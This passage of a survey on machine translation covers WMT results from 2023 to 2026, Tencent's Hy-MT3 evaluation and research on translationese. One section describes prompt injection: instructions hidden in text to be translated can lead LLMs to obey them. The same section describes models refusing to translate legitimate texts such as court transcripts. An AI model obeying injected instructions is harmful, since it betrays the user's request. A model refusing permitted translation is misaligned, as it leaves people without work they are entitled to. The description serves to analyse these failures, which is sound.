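Most of the scaling experiments described so far used networks built only for translation. While researchers were still fitting scaling curves for those networks, general LLMs became good enough to take over much of translation. WMT's annual comparisons show how quickly this happened and how hard it became to find texts that would separate the best systems from one another and from human translators.

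Human translations were already a doubtful standard for judging machine translation in 2023. The professional Chinese-to-English translation that WMT had ordered was worse than most of the machine translations, and the translations between Hebrew and English looked like edited machine output. In 2024, the organisers tested eight LLMs and four online translation services alongside the participants' systems. Kocmi and colleagues reported that year that human translations reached the top group in 7 of 11 language pairs, where a group is a set of entries that could not be clearly separated by their ratings. Machine translation from English to Spanish was close to flawless. Anthropic's Claude and Unbabel's Tower led the 2024 comparison, according to *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, a set of slides by Dranch (2025), one of the following year's organisers.

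### Harder test texts in 2025

WMT then made its test much harder. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems, 36 from participating teams and 24 from the organisers, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. All but one of the teams used an LLM. People judged the translations for 16 language pairs.

To choose the texts, the organisers used a network that predicts from the source text alone how well machines will translate it. They ran it on each paragraph, averaged the results for each document, kept the most difficult documents, and removed by hand any that were merely garbled. For speech, this procedure, called difficulty sampling, eliminated 90% of about 2,700 video clips per language, and the manual check eliminated roughly two thirds of the rest. The organisers applied it only to news, social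 media and speech, because they had too little text of other kinds to be selective.

For the human evaluation, they then narrowed the selection to the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most. Segments that every system translates alike do little to distinguish the systems.

Participants also received whole documents, such as opinion articles, threads from the social network Mastodon with screenshots, and two chapters of an amateur story. The speech clips came with automatic transcripts that still contained errors. A system that processes a whole article at once can keep names consistent, which Microsoft's 2018 system could not do.

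Difficult texts produce more errors per page, so a test set of the same size reveals more about how systems fail. But the scores no longer estimate how often errors occur in ordinary use. Selecting texts by difficulty may also miss some of the most dangerous cases, because a network trained to predict translation quality will tend to pick dense prose and slang over sentences that look easy, such as "Stay 6 feet apart."

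The table shows the six language pairs in which people rated ONLINE-B, WMT's name for one of the commercial translation services. Scores are on the ESA scale from 0 to 100.

| English into | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 | ONLINE-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 90.6 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 67.2 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 | 79.3 | 78.0 |
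| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 72.2 | 53.0 | 60.2 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 68.0 | 47.8 | 51.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 77.0 | 55.7 | 1.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall, finishing in the top group of machines for 14 of the 16 language pairs. It ranked above the human translation for eight pairs (including English to Russian and Czech to German), below it for five, and about level with it for two. The remaining pair, English to Italian, had no human translation. GPT-4.1 shared first place for Czech to Ukrainian and English to Italian and was the best machine for Egyptian Arabic, but it usually finished somewhat behind Gemini.

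WMT lists commercial services as ONLINE-B, ONLINE-G and ONLINE-W, so Google Translate and DeepL do not appear under their own names. It hides the brands to discourage companies from tuning their products to the test. Only ONLINE-B did well enough on automatic metrics to reach the human evaluation. It never beat Gemini, but it finished ahead of Claude 4 for Serbian, Estonian and Icelandic, and ahead of the human translation for Serbian. Dranch, who describes the ONLINE entries as engines such as Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex, therefore overstates the result in concluding that they scored below LLMs on every task.

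Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that included them. Kocmi and colleagues point out that agencies do not check these translations as thoroughly as they would a sworn translation or a published book, and that the annotators' taste in wording may have affected the results. Popov and colleagues also found that machine systems now surpass the human reference on accuracy. The claim that machines match "human quality" is therefore much easier to defend than it was in 2018, if it means the quality of an ordinary commissioned translation rather than the most careful human work.

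Some small systems did surprisingly well. Shy-hunyuan-MT, built on a 7-billion-parameter Hunyuan model from the Chinese company Tencent, scored 87.1 for English to Czech, against 80.8 for GPT-4.1. Algharb, with 14 billion parameters, came first for English to Chinese. But Shy-hunyuan-MT scored only 3.2 for Egyptian Arabic and 1.7 for Bhojpuri, where Gemini scored 94.9. Its developers had probably optimised it much better for a few languages than for others.

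Automatic metrics had ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first for Egyptian Arabic, as they had for every other language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the required Egyptian variety, and Kocmi and colleagues think metrics that estimate quality without a reference translation would probably fail to detect this. The developers had also used two automatic scoring methods to train Shy-hunyuan-MT, which may have inflated its scores, as probably happened with Tower in 2024.

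For most segments, at least one system produced a translation that annotators scored at 90 or more, but even the best system for a language often fell short of that on individual segments. This suggests that the systems don't all fail on the same segments, and that a program that always picked the best translation would be far more reliable than any single system. Part of the effect is luck, however, because the highest of about 18 ratings tends to be too high if the ratings are noisy, and the annotators disagreed a good deal. On a shared set of translations, the correlation between their scores was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese.

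Speech was the hardest kind of text. The top system for English to Estonian scored 71.0 on speech and 96.8 on fiction, although the fiction had not gone through difficulty sampling. For Maasai, a language of Kenya, all the translations were largely unusable. Gemini scored 9.8 and the human translation 9.6. Several systems often wrote in Swahili, which belongs to a different language family. It is hard to know how much of the poor result was due to the systems, because the human translation also scored so low and the annotators barely agreed.

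### The 2026 comparison

WMT (2026) redesigned the evaluation again, planning to have people assess every system except obviously broken ones. In 2025, the organisers had used automatic metrics to choose which systems people would assess. To keep the new design affordable, WMT planned to show annotators fewer and fewer translations from the weaker systems as results came in. It also encouraged human translators to start from machine output and edit it, and left many language pairs without any human translation.

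Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, ranked the 2026 entries with their own scoring program. The entries Wayfinder and Lumen were near the top with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and small open models were near the bottom. Machine output edited by human translators did best, with an average rank of 1.3, while human translations made from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, about the middle of the table. Editing may produce better translations, or the program may give higher scores to text that started as machine output. Kim, Park and Kim left the question to the official human evaluation, which seems wise after the upsets of 2024 and 2025.

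The leading entries no longer rely on a single network producing one translation. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, which reproduces the conference programme, lists Wayfinder as a system that combines several outputs and then checks the result. Other teams entered groups of LLMs that divide the work. One entry, for Northern Sámi, was a rule-based system built from dictionaries and hand-written rules, as older translation software was.

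The new test texts also appear to be harder than the old ones. In *North Small Translate* (2026), researchers at the AI company Cohere call an expanded version of the 2024 test significantly easier than the 2026 test and mostly "solved" by the best systems. The expanded version covers translation from English into 55 languages and dialects. The best systems may still make rare errors on a "solved" test. A test set stops being useful once they all score about the same on it, which can happen long before errors of one in a thousand disappear.

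### The engines behind commercial translators

The companies behind the best-known translation services have also moved towards LLMs. DeepL introduced a specialised language model for translation in July 2024. In 2025, Microsoft began offering business customers a choice between its NMT networks and OpenAI's GPT models, and that December Google announced it was bringing Gemini's translation abilities to Google Translate. So it is misleading to treat ONLINE-B, or any brand name, as a stand-in for old-fashioned NMT. Users usually cannot tell which engine produced a particular translation.

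Dedicated networks still outperform LLMs in some jobs. One study in the proceedings of the 2026 Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation compared LLMs with ModernMT, an NMT system that adapts to a customer's earlier translations. ModernMT did better overall, although Google's Gemini Pro beat it in 6 of 14 languages. The LLMs improved when the researchers gave them well-chosen example translations, especially in low-resource languages. A company with its own archive of approved translations might therefore do better with a dedicated system, particularly if it can't send private documents to an outside LLM.

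### Tencent's test of current systems

In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team compared its new translation models with leading LLMs of late 2026 and several commercial services. The largest of the new models has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so it takes little compute to run.

Tencent scored the translations with its own method, TransRubric, in which an LLM judge checks each translation against a list of criteria, marks each error's type and severity, and gives a score from 0 to 100. Each figure in the table is the average of the scores from two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5. "Thinking" means the model wrote out intermediate reasoning before it translated.

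| System | English and 31 widely supported languages | English and 64 further languages | WMT 2026 texts | Mandarin and five other languages of China | Hard Chinese–English texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, thinking | 96.8 | 96.6 | 92.6 | 92.2 | 94.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, thinking | 95.8 | 94.8 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 94.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, thinking | 95.2 | 93.8 | 89.5 | 92.1 | 93.3 |
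| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking | 95.1 | 95.1 | 89.2 | 90.6 | 92.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, thinking | 94.6 | 94.1 | 87.1 | 86.9 | 91.7 |
| Hy-MT3, 30 billion | 94.8 | 92.7 | 85.6 | 83.9 | 88.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93.8 | 91.7 | 85.9 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.2 | 93.0 | 83.7 | 70.7 | 90.5 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 | 66.5 | 55.8 | 71.1 |
| iFlytek Translator | 87.1 | 76.7 | 60.3 | 76.8 | 74.0 |
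| Volcano Translator | 86.2 | 52.1 | 51.5 | 30.6 | 69.4 |

Tencent did not test Google Translate or DeepL. Microsoft Translator was about 6 points behind GPT-6.1 Sol on ordinary sentences in widely supported languages, but about 23 points behind on the WMT texts and 22 on the hard texts, which are long passages that require specialist knowledge. Some of the gap on the WMT texts may come from the instructions attached to them, which a plain translation service can't follow.

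For the best LLMs, the gap between widely supported languages and the 64 others has almost vanished. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1 on both. In 2023, by contrast, the largest M2M-100 network hallucinated in 11% of its translations for low-resource languages. Tencent calls the 64 languages "lower-resource", but they appear to be the ones that Hy-MT3 newly supports, which include Swedish, Greek and Romanian as well as Somali and Waray. The test sentences have also been public since 2022, so the models' training data may include them. Tencent also left out the WMT texts for Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi, three of the smallest languages in the comparison.

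Tencent also tested translation of text that a separate program had read from images, with some characters missing or misread. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52.0 and Hy-MT3 scored 45.7 on a 100-point scale based on how many requirements a translation meets. No system can recover a word missing from its input, so a translator that does very well on clean text can still translate a photographed menu or medicine label poorly.

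### What thinking mode adds

Without a thinking mode, an LLM starts translating immediately and has to get each token right the first time. In thinking mode, it can first work out an obscure name or compare several readings of a sentence. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran in this mode at WMT in 2025. It generated 16.4 million tokens for the test and cost about $251, while GPT-4.1 generated 3.5 million and cost $32. Kocmi and colleagues could not say how much of Gemini's lead came from the extra reasoning.

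*Hy-MT3* provides a more direct comparison, because Tencent ran several models with and without thinking. Tencent also scored them with GEMBA, an older method that uses an LLM as a judge, in this case OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Thinking usually improves scores under both methods, but the size of the improvement differs between them.

| Model and test | TransRubric, without → with thinking | GEMBA, without → with thinking |
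|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, average of four tests | 84.3 → 94.1 | 79.0 → 82.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, average of four tests | 86.0 → 92.1 | 81.5 → 82.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, languages of China | 76.9 → 90.9 | 68.5 → 68.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B, languages of China | 50.7 → 73.1 | 55.4 → 55.3 |

For translation between Mandarin and languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur, one method shows that thinking improves the score of Google's Gemma 4 by 22 points, and the other shows no improvement. At least one method must be badly wrong for these languages. On the larger groups of languages, both methods show gains for the stronger models. Some very small models hardly benefit from thinking. Gemma 4 E4B, for example, scored 82.1 without it and 82.0 with it on a collection of real-world texts.

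Thinking mode takes several times as much computing power, and sometimes more than ten times. This is also a form of scaling, but the developer has to supply the extra computing power for every translation instead of once during training. An office could reserve thinking mode for contracts and medical letters and use the quicker mode for everything else.

### Fewer errors at the same size

Tencent's paper compares the new 30-billion-parameter model with its predecessor, Hy-MT2, which is the same size. Both models translated 5,000 real-world samples, 500 from each of ten fields, including medicine, law and finance. TransRubric's judges then marked the errors without a human translation for comparison.

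| Share of samples | Hy-MT2 | Hy-MT3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a mistranslation | 56.0% | 31.8% | −43% |
| With an omission or addition | 21.2% | 5.5% | −74% |
| With a wrong or inconsistent term | 28.3% | 17.9% | −37% |
| With a failure to follow instructions | 16.5% | 9.8% | −40% |
| Poor overall (score below 60) | 7.4% | 2.2% | −70% |
| Perfect score of 100 | 25.5% | 40.6% | +59% |

On these figures, the number of poor translations fell from about 370 to 110 out of 5,000. In Tencent's examples, Hy-MT2 mistook a person's name, Xia Yuyu, for "the summer rains". In a headline about a men's hockey team winning a rough exhibition match, it left out that the match was an exhibition. Hy-MT3 got both right.

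Poor translations became rarer faster than mistranslations in general, but an improvement across all translations is enough to produce this effect. Hy-MT2's average score was 83.6, with 7.4% of scores below 60. If the scores followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 16. Adding 7.7 points to every score, which raises the average to Hy-MT3's, would then leave about 2.8% below 60, close to the 2.2% that Tencent reports. The calculation is crude, since scores can't exceed 100, but it suggests that the result doesn't require special progress on the worst cases.

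Scores below 60 also don't reliably identify critical errors. A long medical leaflet with one wrong dose might score well above 60, and a clumsy but harmless advertisement might score below it. Hy-MT3 averaged 92.3 on the 500 medical samples, slightly above its overall average of 91.3, but 500 samples are too few to show how often it makes dangerous errors.

By Tencent's count, the average number of errors per sample fell from 2.14 to 1.13 while the number of parameters stayed the same. This is evidence that translation quality is still improving, even if larger models bring smaller gains, as people who say that scaling has reached its limit often argue. The paper does not explain how training changed, so the improvement may have come from more data, better data, longer training or a better training method, only some of which count as scaling.

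Nor had size stopped mattering. The Hy-MT3 family has three sizes, and the larger ones scored higher on every kind of text.

| Model | English and 31 widely supported languages | Real-world texts | Hard Chinese–English texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3, 1.8 billion | 88.2 | 84.5 | 76.4 |
| Hy-MT3, 7 billion | 93.6 | 89.1 | 83.9 |
| Hy-MT3, 30 billion | 94.8 | 91.3 | 88.9 |
| Hy-MT2, 30 billion | 92.1 | 83.6 | 81.4 |

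The smallest new model slightly outscored the largest old one on real-world texts with about a sixteenth of the parameters, but it was 5 points behind on hard texts. Going from 7 billion to 30 billion parameters raised the score by 1.2 points for widely supported languages and by 5.0 for hard texts. Much larger LLMs did better still on the hard texts, even without thinking, and Tencent suggests that this is because they have more room to store specialist knowledge. This fits the long-tail picture from Hutter's learning theory, since a smaller model can learn the common patterns of a language but has less room to store rare technical terms.

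A larger model isn't necessarily the only solution, because a model could also look up the term or receive a glossary, as a human translator would. Tencent worked with the team behind *Honor of Kings* to collect specialised training data for video game translation, and its paper includes a human evaluation of such translations. Hy-MT3 got a term wrong in 0.08% of the texts, compared with 0.54% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in thinking mode. Rates this low may depend on only a handful of errors, but they show what careful preparation for one narrow use can achieve.

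### Weaknesses of the evidence

Tencent tested its own model with a scoring method it had developed partly to guide its work on its models. Optimizing a model against a particular scorer tends to raise the score faster than it improves the translations, as the WMT results for Shy-hunyuan-MT had shown a year earlier. Tencent also cites Hy-MT2's errors on the 5,000 samples as a reason for building Hy-MT3, so the samples may not be a fully independent test of the new model.

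The two judges may also be biased towards some of the models tested. An LLM may favour wording that resembles its own, or miss errors that it would have made. One judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, ranks first in thinking mode by TransRubric's average across the four general tests. By GEMBA's average it ranks fourth, behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro, although only about half a point separates these four. The other judge, Qwen3.5, belongs to the same family as some of the models tested.

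Tencent used GEMBA for most of the tests, which makes it a useful check on the comparison between Hy-MT2 and Hy-MT3. On the hard texts, the improvement is 7.5 points by TransRubric but only 1.0 by GEMBA. For English and the 31 widely supported languages, it is 2.8 points by TransRubric and 0.5 by GEMBA. The two methods' results are much closer on the 64 newly supported languages, where the GEMBA score rose from 67.4 to 87.2, and on the WMT texts, where it rose from 75.4 to 81.1.

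Tencent did not use GEMBA on the 5,000 real-world samples, and *Hy-MT3* reports no human count of the errors in them. In a separate test on 651 translations, TransRubric agreed with experts about which of two translations was better only 60% of the time, though most of the human annotators did worse. Its judges could have flagged harmless wording as a mistranslation or missed real errors. The fall in omissions and additions is so large that only a very biased judge would show it if there had been no real improvement. The fall in mistranslations is probably real too, but its exact size is less certain.

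A better average can also hide new errors. Hy-MT3 did better than its predecessor on 58.9% of the samples but worse on 15.5%, or about 775. Some of these differences are noise, because TransRubric's score for the same translation varied by about 3 points between runs. But a customer who had checked the old model's translations of a set of safety notices would need to check the new model's translations after the upgrade.

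### Failures that came with language models

An NMT network has learned only to translate its input. An LLM has also learned to answer questions, continue stories and decline harmful requests, and it receives the instruction and the source text as a single sequence of tokens. It has to infer from the context which words are a request and which are text to translate. If a user asks for a German version of an email that ends "Please reply with a list of three hotels", the model might follow that request and list three hotels.

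Someone can exploit this by hiding an instruction in the source text. Zhifan Sun and Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone tested several families of LLMs in 2024 and found that, under certain conditions, larger models were more likely to obey such instructions. Developers have since trained models to resist them, so the result is a poor guide to current systems. Still, it shows that scaling can make a particular failure more common. The larger models probably obeyed the hidden instructions more often because they are better at following instructions in general.

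LLMs also have trouble following instructions. In Tencent's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.7 when a request contained one requirement, such as preserving code or using a glossary, and 84.8 when it contained several. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 87.4 to 75.5. At WMT in 2025, many LLMs could not translate a whole document while keeping its paragraph breaks. GPT-4.1 managed this for 97% of the material, Claude 4 for 68% and the small Llama 3.1 for 27%. The organisers had to give the models the remaining text one paragraph at a time.

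Some LLMs translated into the wrong language or alphabet. Kocmi and colleagues found Hindi mixed into Marathi, and the script used for Hindi in Kannada text. When the task required Serbian in Cyrillic, Llama 3.1 produced 99.7% of its words in Latin letters. Other models, especially small ones such as EuroLLM-9B, copied long stretches of the English source. NMT networks had also copied their input, but an LLM can confuse many more languages and scripts.

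A model may also refuse to translate. Safety training teaches an LLM to decline requests for harmful material, and a court transcript or a patient's account of an assault can contain the same words as such a request. Lisa Vasileva contributed a set of test texts to WMT in 2026 on refusals, hallucinations and output that continues after the translation ends, according to the programme on Machine Translate. A person who gets an apology instead of a translation knows that something went wrong, but software that translates thousands of messages automatically may send the apology to the recipient as if it were the message.

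Additions to the text are harder to notice. Hy-MT3 makes fewer instruction errors than Hy-MT2, and Tencent attributes much of the improvement to the new model no longer completing or extending the source on its own. One example in *Hy-MT3* is an English advertisement that calls a food supplement a "powerful pairing" of creatine and magnesium. Hy-MT2's Chinese translation claimed that the creatine was outstandingly effective and that the two were perfectly combined. The translation reads like an ordinary advertisement, but it makes a stronger claim about a health product than the manufacturer did.

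## Awkward phrasing and errors that only experts notice, 2021–2026

As translation systems improved, more of their remaining errors were slight changes of meaning in otherwise smooth sentences, or wording that a native speaker would not have chosen. These errors take more skill to notice than a garbled sentence, which anyone can spot, so evaluation results came to depend heavily on who did the evaluating.

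### Crowd workers and professionals disagree

In WMT's 2020 Chinese-to-English evaluation, 115 crowd workers compared each translation with a human reference instead of the Chinese source. They ranked a second human translation below all eight machine systems. When Freitag and colleagues had professional translators score the same nine entries using MQM, the human translation ranked first, with 3.62 penalty points per segment against 5.03 for the best machine system.

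The raters and the scoring method both changed in that comparison, so it doesn't show which mattered. But the researchers also had 276 crowd workers and six professionals rate English–German translations on the same scale, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| English–German translation | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Second human translation | 5.20 | 4.90 |
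| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Weakest machine | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The crowd workers gave everything a score of about 5. They put the best human translation only 0.20 points ahead of the best machine, while the professionals put it 1.21 points ahead.

Linguists had made the paraphrase by rewording an existing translation as freely as they could. The professionals preferred it to every machine translation, but the crowd workers ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easier to check against the source. If so, a developer who tunes a system to please such raters will make its translations stiffer.

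Most automatic metrics agreed with the professionals' MQM scores better than WMT's human ratings did, even though those ratings were supposed to be the standard for judging the metrics.

In 2020, accuracy was still the main weakness of machine translation. For English to German, the systems received 4.3 times as many penalty points as the human translators for mistranslation, but only twice as many for awkward style. The human translators did worse than the systems on additions, and also on omissions for Chinese to English. Freitag and colleagues suggest that people sometimes give up a little accuracy to make a text read well.

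### What experts find when they take their time

Popov and colleagues repeated the exercise with LLM-era systems. They took 497 segments from WMT's 2024 English–Russian test, each with one human translation and one from each of the seven top-rated machine systems. Thirteen professional translators judged the resulting 3,976 translations. All had degrees in linguistics or translation and had passed an editing test and an interview.

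The annotators used RATE (Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation). They marked and categorized each error and rated its severity from 1 (an error even a native speaker might overlook) to 5 (a critical error). They then gave the translation separate scores out of 100 for accuracy and fluency. A second group of in-house evaluators, native Russian speakers with advanced English but not necessarily translation experience, judged the same texts with the simpler ESA method that WMT had used.

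| | WMT's annotators | In-house evaluators | Expert translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors per segment | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |

The experts took 11 times as long as WMT's annotators and marked seven times as many errors. The gap was slightly wider for major errors, of which the experts marked eight times as many, although about a third of all the experts' errors had a severity of only 1 or 2.

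The in-house evaluators marked five times as many errors as WMT's annotators with nearly the same method, so the people and the time they took seem to have mattered more than the rules they followed. The methods differed in that the in-house evaluators had extra examples of errors and saw eight translations of each segment together. Seeing several translations at once probably didn't raise the count, because in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment on contrastive scoring, annotators marked 1.9 errors per segment when they saw one translation at a time and 1.5 when they saw three.

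The experts' list of errors is also open to dispute. WMT's annotators had found only 21% of the errors the experts marked, and the in-house evaluators had found 52%. But the experts marked only 65% of the errors the in-house evaluators had found. When Popov and colleagues had in-house evaluators repeat each other's work, any two of them agreed on about 59% of errors. Some apparent carelessness is therefore honest disagreement about what counts as an error.

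The separate scores for accuracy and fluency are the most interesting result.

| English–Russian translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.4 | 78.8 |
| Human translation | 80.8 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4 | 78.1 | 74.8 |
| Unbabel-Tower70B | 76.1 | 81.1 |
| Yandex | 73.9 | 82.8 |
| ONLINE-G | 71.5 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.4 | 69.0 |

Two of the seven systems were more accurate than the human translation, but none was as fluent. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may have surpassed human translators in accuracy while still lagging in fluency. The pattern is clearest in Claude 3.5 and GPT-4, which both did much better on accuracy than on fluency. Five of the six researchers work at Yandex, which had a system in the test. That system came sixth of eight for accuracy and third for fluency, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

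In 2020, machines were furthest behind on meaning. Four years later, the best of them had caught up on meaning but were behind on style. The two studies covered different languages and used different annotators, so the size of the change is uncertain.

"Surpassed human translators" is also a strong phrase for a lead of two or three points over one commissioned translation, in one language pair with abundant training data. The systems date from 2024, and developers have replaced them several times since. Zouhar and colleagues report a newer result for English to Japanese, using systems from 2025. Professional translators who saw one translation at a time ranked the human version fifth of ten. When they saw three side by side, they ranked it third, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and Algharb. Those scores combine accuracy and naturalness, so they can't confirm that machines lead on accuracy and trail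 on naturalness.

The experts marked fluency errors more often than any other kind, with 1.96 per segment compared with 1.16 mistranslations. Errors of meaning were rarer but more serious, with an average severity of 3.89 compared with 2.74 for errors of form. Averaged over all eight translations, 0.75 errors per segment received the top severity of 5. That rating covers any error that badly damages the meaning or readability, so most of these errors would not put anyone in danger. Still, the average is hard to reconcile with the impression given by WMT's scores, which are near the top of the scale for most translations.

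### Errors that read well

WMT's annotators could read the source text and still missed most of what the experts marked. An ordinary reader usually has only the translation, so they can judge how fluent it is but can't check its accuracy.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people confuse fluency with accuracy. In 2018, Marianna Martindale and Marine Carpuat ran a pilot survey in which people saw good translations mixed with faulty ones. Clumsy translations strongly reduced their trust in the system, while fluent translations with the wrong meaning reduced it much less. In 2021, Martindale, Kevin Duh and Carpuat asked annotators how believable they found the output of neural systems, and found that believability was closely related to fluency but not identical to it.

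These were small studies of older systems, and they measured trust and belief, not how many errors readers catch. A direct test would show readers the same error, such as a wrong dose or a missing "not", in a smooth sentence and in a clumsy one, and count how often they noticed it. RATE's comparison of annotators varied the people but not the fluency of the text, so it doesn't test this. Fluent output probably makes errors harder to notice, but the evidence doesn't support an estimate of how much harder.

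Popov and colleagues put omissions in a category of their own because readers cannot notice them. A Russian reader can see when a system has left a word in English, but has no way to tell that a clause is missing if the sentence is complete and grammatical.

### Why the wording stays awkward

LLMs learn from vast amounts of text by native writers, so it is surprising that they produce translationese at all. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause. They had several LLMs translate 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English, and asked three expert translators to mark all unnatural wording. The translators marked more than a fifth of the text in 45% of the Chinese translations and 51% of the English ones.

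In one German sentence, guitar amplifiers *warten mit einer Authentizität auf*. The verb *aufwarten mit* means to offer something, but its parts are far apart in the sentence, and *warten* alone means to wait. A model trained by Li and colleagues translated the phrase as "wait with an authenticity". More often the result is merely odd, as in another translation where people want to "gain more quality of life", which an English writer would phrase as "improve the quality of life".

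Larger models wrote more natural Chinese than smaller ones from the same developer, but for German to English, size made hardly any difference. Asking for natural wording in the prompt did not reliably help, and in one test it made GPT-4 slightly worse. Having the model polish its own draft worked much better, and cut the share of GPT-4's translations with a lot of unnatural wording from 43% to 25%. This suggests that GPT-4 could write more naturally than it did when asked only to translate.

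Li and colleagues suspected that the examples used to train translation models contributed to awkward phrasing. In one widely used training set, their experts found that more than a fifth of the wording was unnatural in 40% of the English–Chinese examples and 34% of the German–English ones. Human translators had written these examples, often following the source closely. A model trained on them may learn to translate phrase by phrase.

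To test this, they had GPT-4 polish about 31,600 training examples and trained two small LLMs on the result. Experts then ranked the output of three versions of one of these models from 1 (most natural) to 3 (least natural).

| Training examples | Average rank, English to Chinese | Average rank, German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Original human translations | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| New translations by GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
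| Original translations polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The middle row is there to rule out the simpler explanation that the model improved just by imitating a stronger one. If that were true, GPT-4's own translations should have worked about as well as its polished versions. They didn't, so the improvement seems to have come from the naturalness of the examples. An automatic estimate of overall quality also rose slightly, which suggests the polishing did not damage the meaning much.

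Discarding bad examples also helped. Li and colleagues ranked the training examples by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token and measures how improbable a text is under a language model. "Gain more quality of life" has a perplexity of 620, compared with 28 for "improve the quality of life". Removing the 20% of examples with the highest perplexity improved both naturalness and estimated quality, but removing much more harmed both.

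These experiments show that translationese comes partly from the training examples. Developers can visibly reduce it by editing 31,600 examples, but they are unlikely to fix it by adding more literal translations to the training data. The experiments used small models and GPT-4, so they do not show how much translationese the LLMs of late 2026 produce.

Besides literal training data, the way a system chooses words can cause awkward phrasing. Ott and colleagues found that a system that always picks the most probable word will overuse common words, even if it has learned the right proportions. Its translations become bland and repetitive, which is a different fault from following the source too closely. Filtering for low perplexity could make this worse, because it favors predictable wording and good writing is not always predictable.

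#### Metrics that reward accuracy first

Developers also get little credit for fixing awkward prose. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) split the errors in five of WMT's MQM datasets into accuracy errors and fluency errors, and ranked the systems by each. In 26% to 33% of system pairs, the more accurate system was less fluent. The total MQM score matched the accuracy ranking for 96% of pairs, but the fluency ranking for only 76%.

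WMT judges metrics against such rankings, so a metric that recognises natural prose well looks worse than it is, and developers are less likely to adopt it.

Part of the bias comes from the annotators, who tend to treat errors of meaning as more severe. The rest comes from which systems are tested. If they differ much more in accuracy than in fluency, accuracy will decide the ranking. Shayegh and colleagues showed this by building artificial systems that differed mainly in fluency. The total score then agreed with fluency for 82% of pairs and with accuracy for 62%.

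Accuracy should surely come first in a safety manual, but this is much less clear for a novel or an advertisement. A single score gives accuracy the same priority in all three.

#### Is some awkwardness unavoidable?

A translation can be awkward because it keeps all the information in the source. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of *Meine Lehrerin ist nett*. "My teacher is nice" is natural English but loses the information that the teacher is a woman. "My female teacher is nice" keeps that information but sounds strange.

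They turned this into a theorem. Let a system's accuracy be the average score of its translations for closeness to the source or a reference. Let its naturalness N be higher the more closely its whole output resembles text that people wrote in the target language, with 0 for output that nobody could tell apart from such text. Then define

A(N) = the highest accuracy of any possible system with a naturalness of at least N

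Raising N only rules out systems, so A(N) either stays level or falls. If a program flips a coin to choose between two systems for each text, its accuracy is halfway between theirs and, for the usual measures of resemblance, its naturalness is at least halfway. The curve therefore can't fall below the straight line between any two of its points, so each equal gain in naturalness lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

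The theorem alone does not prove that making translations more natural makes them less accurate, because a flat line, with no loss of accuracy, would also satisfy it. To support that claim, Flamich and colleagues argue that the most accurate possible translations would almost never match native writing exactly, since languages differ in what they require a speaker to mention. They expect the conflict to be mild between Spanish and Catalan and stronger between German and Japanese. They also had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash produce 1,024 German translations of each test sentence and selected the best ones for different balances of accuracy and naturalness. The more natural selections were less accurate, at least by automatic scores.

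The weaker systems at WMT in 2024 tended to be worse at both accuracy and fluency, and one came at the expense of the other only near the top. Unbabel's Tower, which its developers had tuned for COMET, was very accurate but less fluent than its closest rivals. RATE's scores suggest that most systems were still far from any hard limit. Dubformer beat all six other systems on both accuracy and fluency, so the awkwardness of those six was mostly avoidable.

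### Sentences that need more context

Missing context can cause both awkward phrasing and errors. RATE's instructions for annotators include the English sentence "We've all been there." The literal Russian translation, *Мы все были там*, means that everyone has physically visited the place, while the idiomatic one, *Мы все через это проходили*, means that everyone has had the same experience. The preceding sentence would show which is correct. If it is about missing a flight, the idiomatic translation is correct, but if it is about a museum, the literal one may be.

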